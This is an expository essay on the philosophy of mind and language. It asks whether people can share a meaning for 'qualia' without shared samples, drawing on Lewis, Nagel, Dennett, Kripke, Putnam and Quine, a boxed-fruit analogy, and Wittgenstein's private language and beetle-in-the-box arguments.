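# Defining qualia without shared examples: ostension, private reference and the fruit analogy

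## What "qualia" means and what a shared word requires

Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt qualities of experiences, such as how a lemon tastes to the person tasting it. Some philosophers of mind think nothing is more obvious than qualia, while others deny that they exist. Some of this disagreement is about minds, and some may be about the word. People learn most words from examples that teacher and learner can both inspect. Nobody can inspect another person's experience, so it is unclear whether different people mean the same thing by "qualia", or by "the taste of lemon".

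Examples of qualia are easy to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a stubbed toe, a sip of freshly brewed coffee and the Northern Lights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* uses a single musical note played on a piano and then on a tuba. This example is clearer because the note stays the same and hearing it still feels different. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, asks the reader to look at a glass of milk at sunset. How the milk looks to you then is one quale, how it tastes to you is another, and how it sounds to you as you swallow is a third. Dennett goes on to argue that there are no qualia, so being able to give examples does not settle much.

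Anything that has experiences is phenomenally conscious. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, wrote that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, a formula that later writers borrowed. He warned that the English phrase is a little misleading, since "like" here means how things are for the subject and does not compare one thing with another. A quale is what a particular experience is like for the subject who has it.

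### Four uses of the word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* separates four uses of the term, one broad and three restricted.

In the broad sense, qualia are the qualities a person notices when attending to what an experience is like. If you look at a turquoise patch and then at a brown one, what your experience is like changes. This definition leaves open whether qualia are physical and whether brain science could explain them, so it is hard to deny that qualia in this sense exist.

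Another use of the word assumes more, because it depends on a theory of perception. Someone looking at a painting of a dalmatian can see both the dog and the blobs of paint. Some philosophers have thought that ordinary seeing works in the same way, with the mind viewing an inner, non-physical picture called a sense-datum. They use "qualia" to mean the features of the inner picture that correspond to the blobs.

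Many philosophers who reject inner pictures still accept something like the blobs. They hold that experiences have intrinsic features that represent nothing and that alone make the experiences feel as they do. A feature is intrinsic if it depends only on the thing that has it. Mass, for example, is intrinsic, but weight is not, because it also depends on gravity. A mental state represents something if it is about something, as a belief that there is a hummingbird in the garden is about the hummingbird. An itch, at first sight, is not about anything. Qualia of this sort could change while what the experience represented stayed the same. According to the encyclopedia, this has become perhaps the most common use of "qualia" in recent years.

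The strict sense adds further conditions. In Dennett's version, qualia are ineffable (no description conveys one to somebody unacquainted with it), intrinsic, private, and directly apprehensible in consciousness. He drew up this list to summarize a tradition he wanted to overthrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version leaves out privacy and adds that qualia are nonphysical and that people cannot be mistaken about their own.

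### Lewis and the modern word

The technical use of "qualia" goes back to the American philosopher C. I. Lewis's *Mind and the World Order* (1929), but the word is older. Crane (2000), in *The origins of qualia*, reports that C. S. Peirce wrote in 1866 of "a peculiar quale to every day and every week", a much looser sense than philosophers use now, and that William James occasionally used the term for sensation.

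Lewis divided the experience of seeing a table into what the senses present, which he called the given, and how the mind interprets it. The given contains highly specific qualities, the qualia, which can recur in other experiences. Interpreting them as a table brings expectations, such as that an outstretched hand would meet something hard. Qualia in this sense are not properties of public objects, since the same blue object can produce many different colour qualia in different situations.

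Lewis, who gave "qualia" its technical meaning, thought ordinary language has no names for them, only roundabout phrases such as "looks like". The most a speaker can do, in his view, is specify when a quale recurs or how it relates to other things. If one quale could replace another with all the relations left intact, it would make no difference to anybody's social or practical interests. He concluded that people can understand each other even if their experiences differ in quality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* presents the view, each person needs only to find in their own experience the orderly relations that the other's behaviour indicates. Lewis also declined to call awareness of a quale knowledge, because there was no possibility of error to contrast it with.

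His qualia belonged to the given, which Crane thinks one can fairly call a sense-datum. Later philosophers gave up sense-data, largely because non-physical objects had no place in a scientific picture of the world, so the qualities had to belong to something else. Many of these philosophers also doubted that physical objects could have the qualities, so they assigned them to experiences. Crane thinks this step is much less obvious than its defenders do. He asks whether people who learn what retsina tastes like are learning about an experience or about retsina. "The taste of lemon" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean something about lemons or a quality of the taster's experience, and the worry about shared meaning arises most plainly in the second case.

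### Sharing a referent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) defines reference as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to talk about. A word's referent is the thing or kind of thing it picks out. Two people can share a referent and agree about very little. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman, but the concepts differ, so a person can believe that Cicero was an orator without believing it of Tully, and can later discover that Cicero is Tully.

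People can refer to something even if all their beliefs about it are false. In the lecture notes *The Causal Theory of Reference*, a baby gets the name Napoleon, and the name passes from speaker to speaker until it reaches someone whose beliefs about him are all false. This speaker still refers to Napoleon, because the chain of uses leads back to him. On description theories, roughly, a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions that speakers attach to it, so this speaker would be talking about someone else or no one.

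Whether "qualia" refers to anything can depend on how its reference is fixed. If Dennett's four conditions fix it, the word picks out whatever is ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible, and it refers to nothing if nothing meets all four. But if the word became attached to the felt qualities of experience in some other way, and the four conditions only record what certain philosophers believed about those qualities, the word would still refer even if all four beliefs were false.

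A difference in belief can be hard to tell from a difference in reference. The philosopher Galen Strawson holds that there is an experience of understanding a sentence that does not reduce to images or other sensory accompaniments. Others reply that nothing felt remains once you take away the inner voice, the images and the emotional reactions. Often the two sides are disagreeing about the same subject, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on qualia points out that some writers restrict "qualia" to sensory experience by definition. Someone who uses the word that way can deny that thoughts have qualia without contradicting Strawson.

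### The general word and the particular words

"Qualia" is a word for a kind. Phrases such as "the taste of lemon" and "how turquoise looks", when used about experience, refer to particular qualities of that kind. Whether speakers mean the same kind by "qualia" is a separate question from whether they mean the same quality by one of these phrases.

Even if two people mean the same kind of thing by "qualia", their particular qualia may differ, just as two strangers can mean the same thing by "birthday" and have different dates. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norma and Abby both call Coke cans red and Heineken bottles green, but Abby's experience of seeing a Coke can is like Norma's experience of seeing a Heineken bottle. Philosophers dispute whether such people, called spectrum inverts, are possible. If they are, Norma and Abby might agree completely about what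 qualia are even though "how red looks" refers to a different quality for each of them.

Two people might also get exactly the same quality from a lemon, and mean the same thing by their words for it, but mean different things by "qualia" because one uses the term in the broad sense and the other in the strict sense.

People rarely ask whether their words stand for the same ideas in other people's minds. John Locke wrote in 1690 that speakers suppose they do, since otherwise they would in effect "speak two languages". The thesis *Subjective Experience*, which opens with this passage, treats the assumption that people in shared circumstances have shared experiences as the background to all linguistic exchange. That may well describe how people talk, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true, and two features of experience make it hard to check.

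### Why the assumption is hard to check

Nobody can show another person a sample of a quale. When Napoleon was named, everyone in the room could see the baby. If someone sucks a lemon and names the felt quality of its taste, the others in the room can see the lemon and the grimace, and can suck a lemon themselves, but they cannot inspect what the speaker has named. According to the tradition Dennett describes, physiological and behavioural tests would fail to detect this quality, just as verbal comparison does, so comparing it between people appears "systematically impossible".

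Each person also has only one way of observing their own experience. Nagel's discussion of lightning shows why this is a separate problem. A Martian scientist with no understanding of vision could study lightning without ever grasping how it looks to humans, because lightning exists outside the human point of view and can be observed from others. A blind person and a sighted person can likewise both talk about lightning, and if they suspect that they have attached the word to different things, they can check using thunder and instruments. Nagel holds that two species can refer to a common reality only if their particular viewpoints are not part of that reality. With experience, the viewpoint seems to be the thing in question. He suggests that without the bat's point of view, it is hard to see what would remain of the bat's experience. Likewise, a person who wonders whether today's lemon tastes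 as yesterday's did can taste again and try to remember, but has no other sense with which to check the quality itself.

Both points are open to challenge. Nagel said his claim was not about the privacy of experience. A point of view, as he uses the term, is a type that many creatures can share, and one person can know what another's experience is like if the two people are similar enough. He gives no measure of how similar they must be.

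Some physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, would dispute the claim that a felt quality can be known only by experiencing it. They think a felt quality is a physical or functional property that people can know under two concepts, as they can know one man as Cicero and as Tully, so a neuroscientist might observe from outside what the taster observes from within. Even if they are right, somebody has to work out which brain property goes with which quality. Dennett imagines a machine that feeds one person's visual experience into another's brain, and notes that its builders would have to calibrate it against the two people's reports, so they would still be relying on reports to match the experiences.

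### Arguing about different things

Crane finds it odd that philosophers disagree about whether qualia exist, since how things seem is supposed to be their shared starting point. Asked what qualitative states are, Ned Block borrowed Louis Armstrong's reply to the question of what jazz is, that if you have to ask, you will never know. Michael Tye and Gilbert Harman reflected on visual experience and found it obvious that it has no qualia. Crane's explanation is that the word has a relatively innocuous sense, in which a state's having qualia amounts to its being conscious, and more demanding ones. Block is right that nobody can deny qualia in the innocuous sense, but it is not obvious that there are any in the demanding senses. The same disagreement had arisen over sense-data. G. A. Paul remarked in 1936 that some philosophers could not find such objects and others could not see how anyone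 doubted them.

The confusion is cruder outside the profession. *Why it's so hard to talk about Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines one person insisting that qualia obviously exist. Unable to define them, this person falls back on "you know what I mean", and the other sincerely replies that they don't. Another post, *consciousness as a conflationary alliance term*, argues that people mean widely different things by the related word "consciousness" and do not realise how widely. It draws on interviews that its author calls only somewhat methodical.

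Distinguishing the senses of "qualia" does not settle whether there are qualia in a demanding sense, as Crane makes clear. Dennett rejects even the supposedly innocent notion, which he thinks is confused.

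## Naming a fruit by pointing, and what is lost when each sample is private

An ostensive definition explains a word by pointing to an example of what it applies to, called a sample. A fruit seller can hold up a fruit and ask whether this is what the other person means, but philosophers who disagree about qualia cannot do the same with a quale. The method works well with fruit, though philosophers have found problems with it.

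### How pointing teaches a word

Suppose you have never seen a mangosteen, a tropical fruit with a thick purple rind and white segments inside. A market trader points to one and says "That's a mangosteen". You have to follow her finger and then guess what the word applies to, because she would point the same way whether she meant that particular fruit, its colour, its roundness, the heap it is lying in or the kind of fruit it is. You would probably guess the kind, because that is what traders usually tell customers.

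More samples narrow the guess. She shows you an unripe mangosteen, which is pale green, so the word doesn't mean "purple". She cuts one open, and you learn what to expect inside. Then you pick up a large dark plum and call it a mangosteen, and she shakes her head. She can correct you only because she can see the plum too. Once you can pick out the mangosteens and leave the plums, she has good reason to think that you mean what she means.

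Wittgenstein (1953) argued in *Philosophical Investigations* that an ostensive definition, one given by pointing, "can be variously interpreted in every case". If someone defines "two" by pointing to two nuts, the hearer may suppose that "two" is the name of that group of nuts. If the speaker does want to name the group, the hearer may take the name for a number. A hearer could even mistake a person's name for the word for a colour or a point of the compass.

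Adding the word "number" can help, because "This number is called 'two'" rules out the group of nuts. But this works only for a hearer who understands "number", and explaining that takes more words, which may need explaining too. Wittgenstein thinks pointing succeeds when the hearer already knows what role the word will have. If you know that somebody is about to explain a colour word, they can teach you what sepia is by pointing to a brown patch and saying "That is called 'sepia'". Wittgenstein compares this with learning chess. "This is the king" explains the piece to someone who knows the rules, or has at least watched enough board games to know what a piece is, but anyone else learns only what the object is called.

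The customer at the stall already knows the words "fruit" and "ripe", can ask "what's that called?", and has bought fruit before, none of which is true of a small child. Wittgenstein thought that Augustine had described children learning to speak as if they were travellers in a foreign country, who already have a language and only need the local words. In his own example, a teacher points to a slab and says "slab" to a builder's child. The child cannot yet ask for a thing's name, so Wittgenstein calls this ostensive teaching, not ostensive definition. The child is also trained in what to do when somebody calls out "slab", and with different training the same pointing would have led to a quite different understanding.

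Wittgenstein argues that no single act or feeling occurs every time a person attends to a colour. If someone tells you to look at the marvellous blue of a vase and ignore its shape, you might put up a hand to hide the outline, or stare and try to remember where you last saw that blue. A person mixing paint to match the sky does something else. Whether someone "pointed to the colour" also depends partly on what happens before and after the pointing. This is a reply to the objection that the hearer needs no language, only a correct guess about whether the speaker means the colour or the shape.

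He then imagines a speaker who always does the same thing when attending to a shape, following the outline with the eyes and feeling a certain way. The speaker points to a circular object and says "That is called a 'circle'". A hearer could watch the speaker's eyes, and even feel everything the speaker feels, and still understand the word differently. The hearer's later behavior shows how they understood it, for instance what they point to when someone says "Point to a circle".

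The example matters for qualia because, if Wittgenstein is right, feeling what another person feels would not be enough for you to know what they mean by their word for it. You would also have to know which feature of the feeling the word was for.

### Gavagai

The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised a more radical doubt in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language with only people's behavior and surroundings as evidence. A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist asks "Gavagai?" on various occasions, finds that people agree when there is a rabbit about, and writes down "rabbit" as the translation.

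Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, and an instance of rabbithood. "Gavagai" could be a word for any of these, and more pointing will not settle which, since nobody can point to a rabbit without pointing to its parts. A linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same as". If the local phrase means "is part of the same animal as", then "gavagai" can mean "undetached rabbit part" and every answer will be the same as if it meant "rabbit". Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which of these things the word refers to.

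Many philosophers find Quine's conclusion hard to believe. Even if he is right, his argument gives no special reason to worry about qualia, because his example involves a rabbit that both people can see. If the argument defeats shared reference for "the taste of lemon", it also defeats it for "rabbit". Such a difference in reference also seems harmless. The example is set up so that a person who meant "undetached mangosteen part" could shop at the same stall as everyone else for life without a misunderstanding.

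### Kinds behind the samples

Some philosophers think the samples themselves can settle much that the hearer's guesses leave open. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) imagines people naming gold by declaring it to be "the substance instantiated by the items over there", or by almost all of them. "Almost all" allows for a few lumps of iron pyrites, or fool's gold, in the pile. If the pile turned out to be more seriously mixed, people might decide there were two kinds of gold, or drop the word.

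On this account, the word covers whatever is of the same kind as the samples, and the features people first used to recognise that kind do not define it. Kripke imagines that gold is really blue and looks yellow only because of an optical illusion common in mining areas. He thinks newspapers would then report that gold had turned out to be blue, not that gold did not exist. Something can also have all the features people use to recognise gold and still not be gold.

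*Meaning and Reference* (Putnam, 1973) gives a similar account of "water". Someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water". The definition presupposes that the liquid is the same as most of what other speakers call water. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker does not intend the definition to stand. It may take any amount of scientific work to discover whether two samples are the same liquid.

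Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its lakes and seas contain a different liquid, XYZ, which is indistinguishable from water at ordinary temperatures and pressures. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Two men, one on each planet, might have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings, yet "water" applied to H2O when one of them used it and to XYZ when the other did. Putnam concludes that a speaker's psychological state does not by itself determine what the speaker's words apply to.

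Speakers can also use a word for something they cannot recognise. Putnam says he cannot tell an elm from a beech, but "elm" still applies to elms when he uses it, because other speakers can tell them apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Most people who wear gold rings leave testing for gold to someone else, and Kripke adds that people who have never seen gold can use the word because they learned it from others.

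On this account, two people who learned "mangosteen" in different towns, from different fruits, and who have different ideas about how it grows, still mean the same thing by it if the fruits were of the same kind. If the fruits were of different kinds, the two people's words apply to different things, however alike the fruits seem.

This leaves open which kind the word names. The Australian philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny point out that an echidna, a spiny egg-laying animal, is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, so someone who points to one and names "that kind of thing" could mean any of these. Philosophers call this the qua-problem, from the Latin for "as", because the animal could be a sample as an echidna or as a mammal. Pointing to more echidnas would not settle the question, but refusing to apply the word to a cow would rule out "mammal" and "vertebrate".

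A popular answer is that the speaker has a description in mind, such as "that animal species". Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, gives two reasons to be dissatisfied with it. First, if cats turned out to be demons, the description would be false of them, and it would turn out that there were no cats. Kripke and Putnam are both inclined to say instead that cats would have turned out not to be animals. Second, "animal species" must have acquired its own reference somehow, which raises the same problem again. Children in fact learn "dog" before "animal" and "car" before "vehicle".

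Reinikainen thinks that causes can settle what a word refers to when a speaker points at a sample, even without a description. A speaker points at a cat because of features such as its whiskers, its hunting and its appealing looks. Being a cat explains why these features occur together, but being a mammal does not, since many mammals lack them. Having whiskers does not explain why something is a cat. So "cat" comes to refer to cats. He confines the argument to large observable kinds such as elephants, gold and water, and does not extend it to highly theoretical words like "electron". The argument requires a cluster of noticeable features with one explanation, which a mangosteen has.

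### Separating the two losses

A quale differs from a mangosteen on a stall in two ways: only its owner can examine it, and the owner can examine it in only one way. A fruit could have either limitation without the other, so there are four possible cases.

| | The fruit is open to several senses | The fruit can only be tasted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone examines the same fruit | Case A | Case B |
| Each person has a fruit in a sealed box | Case C | Case D |

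In Case A, two people at a market stall share a mangosteen, and one finds it sweet and the other sour, perhaps because one of them has just brushed their teeth. They can see that they are eating halves of the same fruit, so they know they disagree about its taste, not about which fruit they mean. If they doubt that it is a mangosteen, they can compare it with another one, look for seeds, or ask a botanist. Someone who has lost the sense of taste can still use the word "mangosteen" correctly. The kind of misunderstanding Wittgenstein describes can still happen, but people can clear up each case individually.

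In case B, nobody can see or smell the fruit or feel its texture, but everyone can taste it from the same bowl. If two people disagree about a spoonful, they can taste again or ask more people, but they can no longer check by looking. If someone secretly refilled the bowl with another fruit that tasted the same, nobody would know.

They still share a sample and can correct one another. The host can serve spoonfuls from several unmarked bowls and see who picks out the right one. People can be good at this even if they are bad at remembering or describing a taste. On AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, a philosopher asked about the taste of avocado expects to do pretty well in a blind tasting but has trouble conjuring up the taste while sitting in an office drinking water.

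Because the tasters share a bowl, differences between them also need not affect the word. Even if two people had quite different experiences from the same bowl all their lives, their word would still apply to what was in it, just as "water" applied to H2O on Earth before anyone knew what water was. But Case B makes it less clear which kind they have named. The tasters notice only a taste, which a particular mixture of sugars and acids might explain as well as the species of the fruit does. This would make Reinikainen's answer to the qua-problem harder to apply.

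Some philosophers would say that the taste of lemon itself belongs under case B. If a taste is a quality of the thing tasted, a possibility Crane raises about retsina, everyone who shares a lemon is sampling the same quality, through the one sense that can detect it. Nobody's sample is then private, so the problem of shared meaning is no worse than it is for an invisible fruit.

In case C, each person has a fruit in a box that only they can see or reach into. They can look at, feel, smell, weigh, cut and eat the fruit. Everyone calls the fruit in their own box a "zib". Nobody can examine anyone else's zib, so nobody can point to a shared example or correct someone who calls a plum a zib.

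The owners can still find out a lot. If a zib tastes bitter one morning but looks, smells and feels as it always has, its owner can suspect a problem with their tongue. Owners can also describe their zibs to one another, because they learned words like "purple" and "round" from things outside the boxes. If one says that hers is purple and the size of a tennis ball, and another says that his is long, yellow and curved, they have discovered that "zib" covers two fruits without seeing inside each other's boxes. They can also run tests and report the results, such as whether the fruit floats in water. Two botanists who could exchange letters but never specimens would be in much the same position.

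The owners would have to trust each other to be honest and careful. Even then, their descriptions might not settle whether they had the same kind of fruit. In the Twin Earth example, the two men in 1750 could have exchanged letters about their lakes and agreed on every point, even though the liquids were different. Likewise, if each owner uses "zib" for whatever is of the same kind as the fruit in their own box, two owners' descriptions can match completely while the word applies to different things. The owners could avoid this by agreeing to call anything that fits the common description a zib. They would then share a meaning, but the word would no longer be tied to the kind of fruit any of them had.

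In case D, each person has a fruit in a sealed box and can only taste it. An owner can taste it again and judge whether it seems the same as last time. If it seems different, the fruit or the owner's tongue may have changed, or the owner may be misremembering, and the owner has no other information about the fruit to help decide which.

The letters between owners also become much less informative. The philosopher on AskPhilosophers suggests that people have no "purely qualitative" language for how things taste to them. They describe a taste by comparing it with the taste that some external substance typically causes, so even "salty" means something like "tastes similar to the taste of salt". A letter saying that a zib is rather like a lychee would mean something to a reader who had eaten lychees. But if people had only ever tasted what came out of their own boxes, the comparison would only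 relate one private sample to another.

Case D corresponds to qualia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes qualia in the broad sense as the "introspectively accessible" aspects of mental life, which identifies them by the only way their owner can reach them. Introspection, meaning attention to one's own mind, takes the place of tasting. Wittgenstein's argument against a private language includes a similar picture, in which everyone has a box and calls what is in it a "beetle".

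The tasters who shared a common bowl could not detect an impostor, but they all had the same thing to be right or wrong about. The owners who could look into their boxes might have had no common thing, but they could at least describe the contents in words that others understood. In case D, the owners need description because they have no common sample, but they can describe little because they can only taste. Losing the common sample is more serious for reference than losing a second sense, because without a common sample the word may apply to different things for different tasters. Losing a second sense mostly makes this harder to find out.

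A person in case D might still feel that they could easily give "zib" a meaning by tasting the fruit attentively and saying the word. Wittgenstein warned against a similar idea about public objects. He describes a philosopher staring at an object and repeating its name over and over, as if naming were a remarkable mental act that joined a word to a thing. The trader taught you "mangosteen" by pointing, but also by selling you some, refusing you the plum and so on, and she could tell from your later use of the word whether you had learned it.

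### A box with many fruits

A box with one fruit in it is a fair model for a phrase like "the taste of lemon". "Qualia" is a more general word, closer to "fruit". If "fruit" follows the pattern of "dog" and "animal", children learn it after "apple" and "banana". They hear it applied to apples, bananas, grapes and lemons, which differ in colour, shape, size and taste, and have to work out what these have in common. The variety helps, because a child who had only heard "fruit" applied to apples might well think it meant "apple".

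Children also don't need the same samples to learn what fruit is. If one child grows up with mangosteens and durians and another with apples and pears, they will disagree about what a typical fruit is like, but each will recognise the other's samples as fruit on first seeing them.

Everyone has many varied experiences, such as having an itch, smelling coffee, hearing a tuba and burning their tongue. A better model of "qualia" is therefore a sealed box of many fruits, which the owner can taste but do nothing else with. The owner can notice that the fruits are all different and ask what they have in common. Two people whose boxes had no fruit in common could conceivably both arrive at the concept "fruit". If so, it may be easier for people to share a meaning for "qualia" than for "the taste of lemon", because the general word does not require their particular experiences to match.

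A variety of samples does not replace the trader's refusal to call the plum a mangosteen, however. An owner whose box holds only fruit has nothing in it to contrast with fruit. Some writers try to supply the contrast by listing things that are and are not examples of experience. Without a contrast, one owner may take the word to mean "fruit" and another "food" or "sweet things", and each will find that the word fits everything in the box.

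People who learn a word from shared samples can still mean different things by it. A botanist and a cook may have learned "fruit" from much the same apples and bananas, but the botanist counts tomatoes and cucumbers as fruits, since they develop from the flower and contain the seeds, while the cook counts them as vegetables. They discover the difference when someone suggests putting a tomato in a fruit salad. The disagreement over whether thoughts have a felt quality of their own, as Galen Strawson believes, could also come from a difference in meaning. But it would be harder to discover, because no one can examine another person's experiences.

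### Where the analogy fails

If two owners sawed open their boxes, they could put their zibs side by side and compare them, as in case A. So it is clear what it means for two boxes to contain the same fruit, even while they stay shut. It is much less clear what the equivalent of opening the box would be for an experience. Even Dennett's imaginary machine for sharing visual experiences would not provide one, since its builders would still depend on people's reports.

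Physicalists may think that the box has always had a window through which a neuroscientist could look. On that view, qualia are really in case A, although nobody yet knows which of the things visible through the window is the taste of lemon. Those who think a brain scan would leave out the felt quality would say the neuroscientist is looking at the outside of the box.

Another difference is that a fruit exists whether or not anyone tastes it. Kripke makes the same point about light and heat. People first identified heat as whatever produces a certain sensation, but heat would have existed even if nobody had been able to feel it. If some creatures got the sensation of heat from light, that would not make light heat. People used the sensation only to pick out something in the world, which physicists later found to be the motion of molecules.

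Kripke thinks that heat might have existed without being felt, but that each pain is necessarily a pain. He asks his readers to consider whether a particular sensation they once had could have existed without being a sensation. He uses this against the theory that pain is identical to a brain state, because it seems at least possible for the brain state to occur without pain. Many physicalists reject the argument. But if a pain is essentially something felt, then anything that felt exactly like pain would be pain, whereas something can seem to be gold or a mangosteen without being one.

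This both helps and hurts the person in case D. It helps because it rules out one kind of mistake. A speaker can point to a glass of gin believing that it holds water, but nobody can name a pain and then discover that it only felt like one. It hurts because people with different beliefs about mangosteens could share a referent only because their samples had a common nature, which botanists could investigate. If a quale is nothing more than how it feels, the samples have no such underlying nature. Two people have the same quale if their experiences feel the same, but neither person can feel both experiences to compare them.

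Unlike the boxes in the story, experiences are connected to other things. Kripke notes that English has no name for the sensation that heat produces other than "the sensation of heat", so people refer to it by its usual cause. In the story, this would be as if a van delivered a fruit to every box whenever people sucked lemons, and everyone agreed to call it "the lemon one". People would then use the phrase on the same occasions, but nobody could see whether the van had left the same fruit at every house. Some philosophers have argued that phrases like "sensation of yellow" could not be part of a language unless something observable from outside, such as yellow things, identified what they referred to. Kripke regards that question as independent of his own view.

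The least secure part of the analogy is the idea that a person has an experience in front of them the way an owner has a fruit. When somebody eats a mangosteen, there is the fruit and there is the tasting of it, and the felt quality of the taste seems to belong to the tasting. Nobody then tastes the tasting, and if they did, the second tasting would presumably have a felt quality too. A dialogue about qualia in Physiology News, the magazine of the Physiological Society, raises the same point. One speaker explains that qualia are the qualities of the sensations he has when he sees the world. The other asks whether, on this view, when he looks at a black font there is not only the font but "something else that is inside your head", and he happily agrees. The fruit analogy assumes this extra thing from the start by putting something in the box.

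Someone who disagrees can still say that people taste things differently. But for them, whether two people's experiences match is a question about how each person tastes a lemon, and it is misleading to treat it as a question about the contents of two boxes. They also would not describe introspection as a single sense working without the others. If having an experience is not a way of observing it, the person in case D is not like someone who can taste a fruit but cannot see it.

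A fruit also stays in its box overnight. An owner who tastes it on Monday and again on Tuesday has only those two tastings to go on, but both are of the same fruit, so if they differ, the owner can ask which was misleading. But the experience of tasting a lemon on Monday is over by that evening. Someone who tastes another lemon on Tuesday and uses Monday's word for the experience has to rely on memory of the first sample.

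## Wittgenstein's argument against a private language

Wittgenstein imagined someone in a position much like this lemon taster's. In *Philosophical Investigations*, a person keeps a diary of a certain sensation by writing "S" in a calendar on every day that it occurs. Nobody else can inspect the sensation, and the diarist cannot explain the sign to anyone. Many readers took Wittgenstein's point to be that the diarist could forget what the sensation was like, but others think he was asking whether the diarist ever gave "S" a meaning at all.

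### What makes a language private

The words of Wittgenstein's private language refer to what only the speaker can know, the speaker's immediate private sensations, so nobody else can understand it. People who merely talk to themselves do not have such a language. Wittgenstein imagines human beings who speak only in monologue, and he thinks that an explorer who watched and listened might manage to translate their talk, and could then predict what they would do. A diary in a secret code is not in a private language either, because somebody could in principle decipher the code, however obscure, as Candlish and Wrisley point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*. The same is true of a dying language with one remaining speaker, since other people could still learn it.

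Ordinary words for sensations don't qualify as a private language, because people with toothache groan and hold their jaws, and adults can use such occasions to teach children the word. So Wittgenstein has to suppose that the speaker has a sensation with no natural expression and simply links a name to it. Candlish and Wrisley warn against picturing an ordinary person who is temporarily paralysed. The sensations might belong to something like the soul as Descartes conceived it, whose mental life never shows in anything a body does. Readers who imagine keeping the diary themselves bring in the public language they already speak.

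Few philosophers have openly proposed a private language. Bertrand Russell came close in a lecture published in 1918, where he said that the vocabulary of a logically perfect language would be largely private to one speaker. He thought that a name, strictly speaking, can stand only for something the speaker is acquainted with, and he admitted that such a name would seldom mean the same thing two moments running. Candlish and Wrisley think Wittgenstein probably had Russell in mind, but they also think some philosophers rely on the idea without ever stating it. Descartes, for example, doubted that there was a world outside his mind but assumed he could still identify his own experiences and think about them. He was not entitled to assume this if a private language is impossible.

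### The diary

The diarist cannot define "S" in words, because other people could then understand the definition. That leaves only ostensive definition. The diarist cannot point to the sensation with a finger, but can concentrate on it while writing the sign, and so "point to it inwardly".

Wittgenstein asks what this ceremony is for, since a definition should establish what a sign means. The diarist answers that concentrating does this by fixing the connection between the sign and the sensation in memory. But that can only mean that the diarist will remember the connection correctly in future, and in this case, Wittgenstein says, "I have no criterion of correctness". Whatever seems right to the diarist will be right, "and that only means that here we can't talk about 'right'".

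Suppose the diarist writes "S" on Monday and again on Thursday. Candlish and Wrisley consider two possible meanings for Thursday's "S". The first is the kind of sensation the diarist is having on Thursday. The entry then cannot be false, because the sensation it reports also supplies its meaning. Wittgenstein compares this to someone who says "But I know how tall I am!" and lays a hand on top of his head. The second possible meaning is the kind of sensation the diarist named on Monday. Then something must have happened on Monday to settle which later sensations would count as S, and the diarist's memory of Monday cannot make that true.

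Wittgenstein compares checking one memory against another with looking something up in a dictionary that exists only in the imagination. If you are unsure when a train leaves, you might picture the timetable page. This can help, but only because there is a real timetable that your picture can match or fail to match. Without one, checking your memory this way is like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true.

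He then imagines a use for "S". The diarist discovers that whenever the sensation occurs, a manometer shows a rise in blood pressure. The diarist can now report a rise without using the instrument, and the manometer can show that a report is wrong. But it no longer matters whether the diarist recognises the sensation correctly, as long as the reports of blood pressure are right. Candlish and Wrisley conclude that "S" has acquired a meaning, but a public one. It could mean "the sensation of my blood pressure rising", or just "blood pressure rising".

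### The beetle in the box

In Wittgenstein's beetle story, each person has a box that nobody else can look into, and says they know what a beetle is only by looking in their own. Everyone might have something different in their box, and the thing might even keep changing. Wittgenstein says that if the word "beetle" still has a use among these people, they do not use it as the name of a thing. The contents of the box have no place in their language-game, his term for an activity in which people use words, since the box might even be empty.

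Wittgenstein's conclusion about the beetle differs from the one about the zibs. Each zib owner used "zib" for the kind of fruit in their own box, so the word applied to different things depending on who used it. Wittgenstein argues that if people would use "beetle" in the same way whatever their boxes held, the word they share does not name the contents of any box.

Wittgenstein considers a natural compromise, on which a word like "red" has a public meaning and also refers, for each speaker, to something only that speaker knows. He thinks adding the private reference doesn't help to explain what the word does. He likens it to casting a sidelong glance at a private sensation while speaking, as if to say to oneself "I know all right what I mean by it", which makes no difference to what anyone else understands.

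The beetle story's conclusion is conditional. If people treat sensation words as names for inner objects, the object drops out as irrelevant. The story can look like a denial that people have sensations or can talk about them, but Wittgenstein rejected that model and took it as obvious that people talk about their sensations every day. The philosopher C. W. K. Mundle objected that Wittgenstein went too far in saying that the box might be empty, since people have good evidence from behavior and descriptions that others feel pain. Coelho (2009), in *The Private Language Argument*, answers that Mundle mistook the story for a description of people's real situation, when Wittgenstein meant to show what follows from the model of inner objects.

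Some ways of talking about qualia do fit the model. Someone describes a beetle if they say that the taste of lemon is what remains after you set aside the puckered mouth, the word "sour", the comparison with limes and everything else that another person could observe or understand. The word "qualia" might still have a shared meaning, such as "whatever is in the box", but people could use it without knowing whether the contents matched, and even if their own boxes were empty.

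### The argument from memory

Wittgenstein never used the phrase "private language argument", and he did not set his remarks out as premises and a conclusion. Other philosophers have found several different arguments in them.

On a common early reading, the diarist must apply "S" to the same kind of sensation each time to use it correctly, but has only memory to go on. Memory can be mistaken, and nobody else can correct it. On this reading, it makes no sense to call a use correct if nobody could correct a mistake.

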